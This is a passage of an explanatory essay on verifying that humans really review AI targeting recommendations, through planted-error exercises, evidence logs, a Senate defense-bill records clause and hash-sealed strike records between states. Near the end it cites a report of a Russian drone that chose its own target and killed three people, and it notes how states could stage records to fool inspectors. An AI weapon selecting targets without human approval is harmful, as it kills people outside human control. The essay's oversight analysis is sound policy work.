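This method measures what reviewers achieve, so a reviewer can't improve her score by leaving a file open. But the 60 percent assumes that people who hardly look catch none of the planted errors and that people who examine the evidence catch 90 percent. If those who hardly look still reject 10 percent by luck, the share that got real review is (54 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 55 percent. If those who examine the evidence are tired and catch only 70 percent, the share is 54 ÷ 70, or 77 percent. A low catch rate can therefore mean that few decisions got a review or that many got a poor one. Logs of opened files could help distinguish the two.

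Airports test luggage screeners during normal work by using software to insert images of guns or bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags. The software records whether the screener notices each image and, if she misses one, shows her a message that it was a test image.

If a planted error in a targeting system marks a clinic as a target, a reviewer who misses the error approves an attack on the clinic. Engineers could block the order before it reached a weapon, but the block might fail. Planted data could also get into other systems, as a training scenario did at NORAD in 1979. If an air defense crew knew that some of the missiles on its radar were fake, it might dismiss a real one as a test. These are good reasons to plant errors only in exercises that are cut off from live weapons and databases.

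However, people may be more careful in exercises because they know that someone is watching and that some of the targets are probably wrong. A fair test also needs a realistic error rate, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. If the rate is 1 percent, organizers would need 10,000 recommendations to plant 100 errors. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

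On the other hand, nobody dies in an exercise, so some reviewers may take it less seriously. Overall, the results are probably too favorable, but by how much is unknown. One check is to compare time logs from the exercise and the war. If reviewers spent six minutes on each file in the exercise and 40 seconds in the war, their exercise score is a poor guide to how many errors they caught in the war.

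### Secrecy, missing records and staff who adapt

All of these methods need access to records that armed forces rarely share. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required the senior review under Directive 3000.09. After the 2023 revision, officials declined to disclose even that, and one told DefenseScoop they could say little because the matter was "not unclassified".

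An enemy who learned that a ship's crew could check only four radar tracks a minute would know how many missiles to send. The number of strikes reviewed in the previous quarter would be much less useful to them.

Missing records are a problem even for auditors with full access. Records stored only on a drone, for example, are hard to recover after it explodes. Suppose auditors select 300 decisions, cannot find the records for 30, and determine that 20 of the other 270 were unreviewed. If they leave out the 30, the unreviewed share is 7.4 percent. If all 30 were properly reviewed, the share is 6.7 percent, and if none were, it is 16.7 percent. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, because staff in a hurry are likely to skip both the review and the paperwork.

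Staff may also change their behavior to suit the measure. In *Updated e-Points system*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the points as a direct incentive for units to destroy more targets, and says units have ordered more than 20 billion hryvnias' worth of equipment through the marketplace. The program also multiplies points for innovative uses of uncrewed systems. The system seems a sensible way to supply the units that use equipment best, but a pilot who breaks off an attack because she sees a civilian apparently earns no points.

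Auditors could ask officers afterward what a video showed, such as how many vehicles were in a yard, to make it harder to pass off a briefly opened file as a review. The Cipher Brief suggests tying funding to measures such as robust logging. Rewarding complete records is safer than rewarding a low unreviewed share, because it lets commanders report a high share without losing funding.

### Record-keeping in the Senate defense bill

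The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act would make some of this easier. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". An auditor could then see which image led the software to a building and how it ranked the building against others. For a large neural network, a record of the "logic" might be little more than a score, since even its engineers often can't explain a particular output.

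This requirement covers the software's part of the decision. A record of why the software recommended a building does not show whether the officer opened the video. Congress could fix this by also requiring a log of the evidence each reviewer opened, which would be easy to add once the system was storing the rest.

The draft would also create an incident repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If a reviewer rejected a strike because she noticed that the target was a school, her report could count as a near miss, and enough such reports would help analysts estimate how often the software is wrong. For people to be willing to report, the military would probably need a rule like the one in American civil aviation, where pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. The repository would still miss most nominal approvals,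 because an officer who approves a correct target without looking has caused no incident.

Neither clause is confirmed to have survived. The research title of the U.S. House of Representatives' compromise text of December 8 lists no section on incidents or target-selection records. It does list a test and evaluation repository, but that appears to be a different provision. The clauses could be in another part of the bill.

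Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would do much of the checking. Congress created the office in 1983 to test weapons independently of the officials who buy them. It does not audit wartime strikes, but it would be a natural choice to run exercises with planted errors. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half, to 46 people, and it also faces the proposed two-thirds budget cut. With both cuts, it could hardly take on this work.

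### Checks between states

A government that audits itself may satisfy its own legislature, but its rivals have little reason to believe the result. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from the outside whether a drone waits for its operator's approval, and a software update could change that after the inspectors leave.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that each state keep a sealed record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon. The record would include the video and other data the operator received and the commands she gave. The seal is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the whole record. Changing a single frame of the video would produce a completely different string, and nobody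 can reconstruct the video from the string.

The state would give the hash to an international organization soon after the attack and keep the record secret. If another country later claimed that a drone had chosen its own target, inspectors could ask to see the record of that one attack. They would hash the record and compare the result with the stored hash. A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the state handed over the hash.

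Inspectors could also audit records at random. If a state had deposited 13,000 hashes, they could pick 300 and ask the state to open the matching records. The state could not prepare those records in advance because it would not know which ones the inspectors would pick. A record the state refused to open would count as a failure.

The main weakness is that a hash protects a false record as well as a true one. A state could stage a video of an attentive operator and hash it. It could also leave out an attack, and inspectors would notice only if they learned of the attack from another source, such as satellite images. A genuine record would show that a person had the video and pressed the button. That would rule out a weapon that chose its target without human approval, but not an operator who approved everything she was shown. To establish direct review, the record would also need to show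 which evidence the operator opened and for how long.

Investigators can check the other side's weapons without its cooperation by examining wreckage. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the drone's wreckage, with unencrypted object-recognition code they could still read. Such code can show what kinds of object the software was built to look for. It is weaker evidence of whether an operator picked the target that day, unless the module also stored a flight log.

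Encryption could easily prevent such inspections. Breaking Defense reports that Ukraine already encrypts the guidance software on its drones so that Russia can't copy it. That is a legitimate precaution, but it would also make it harder for Russian investigators to learn from a Ukrainian wreck what its software was built to attack.
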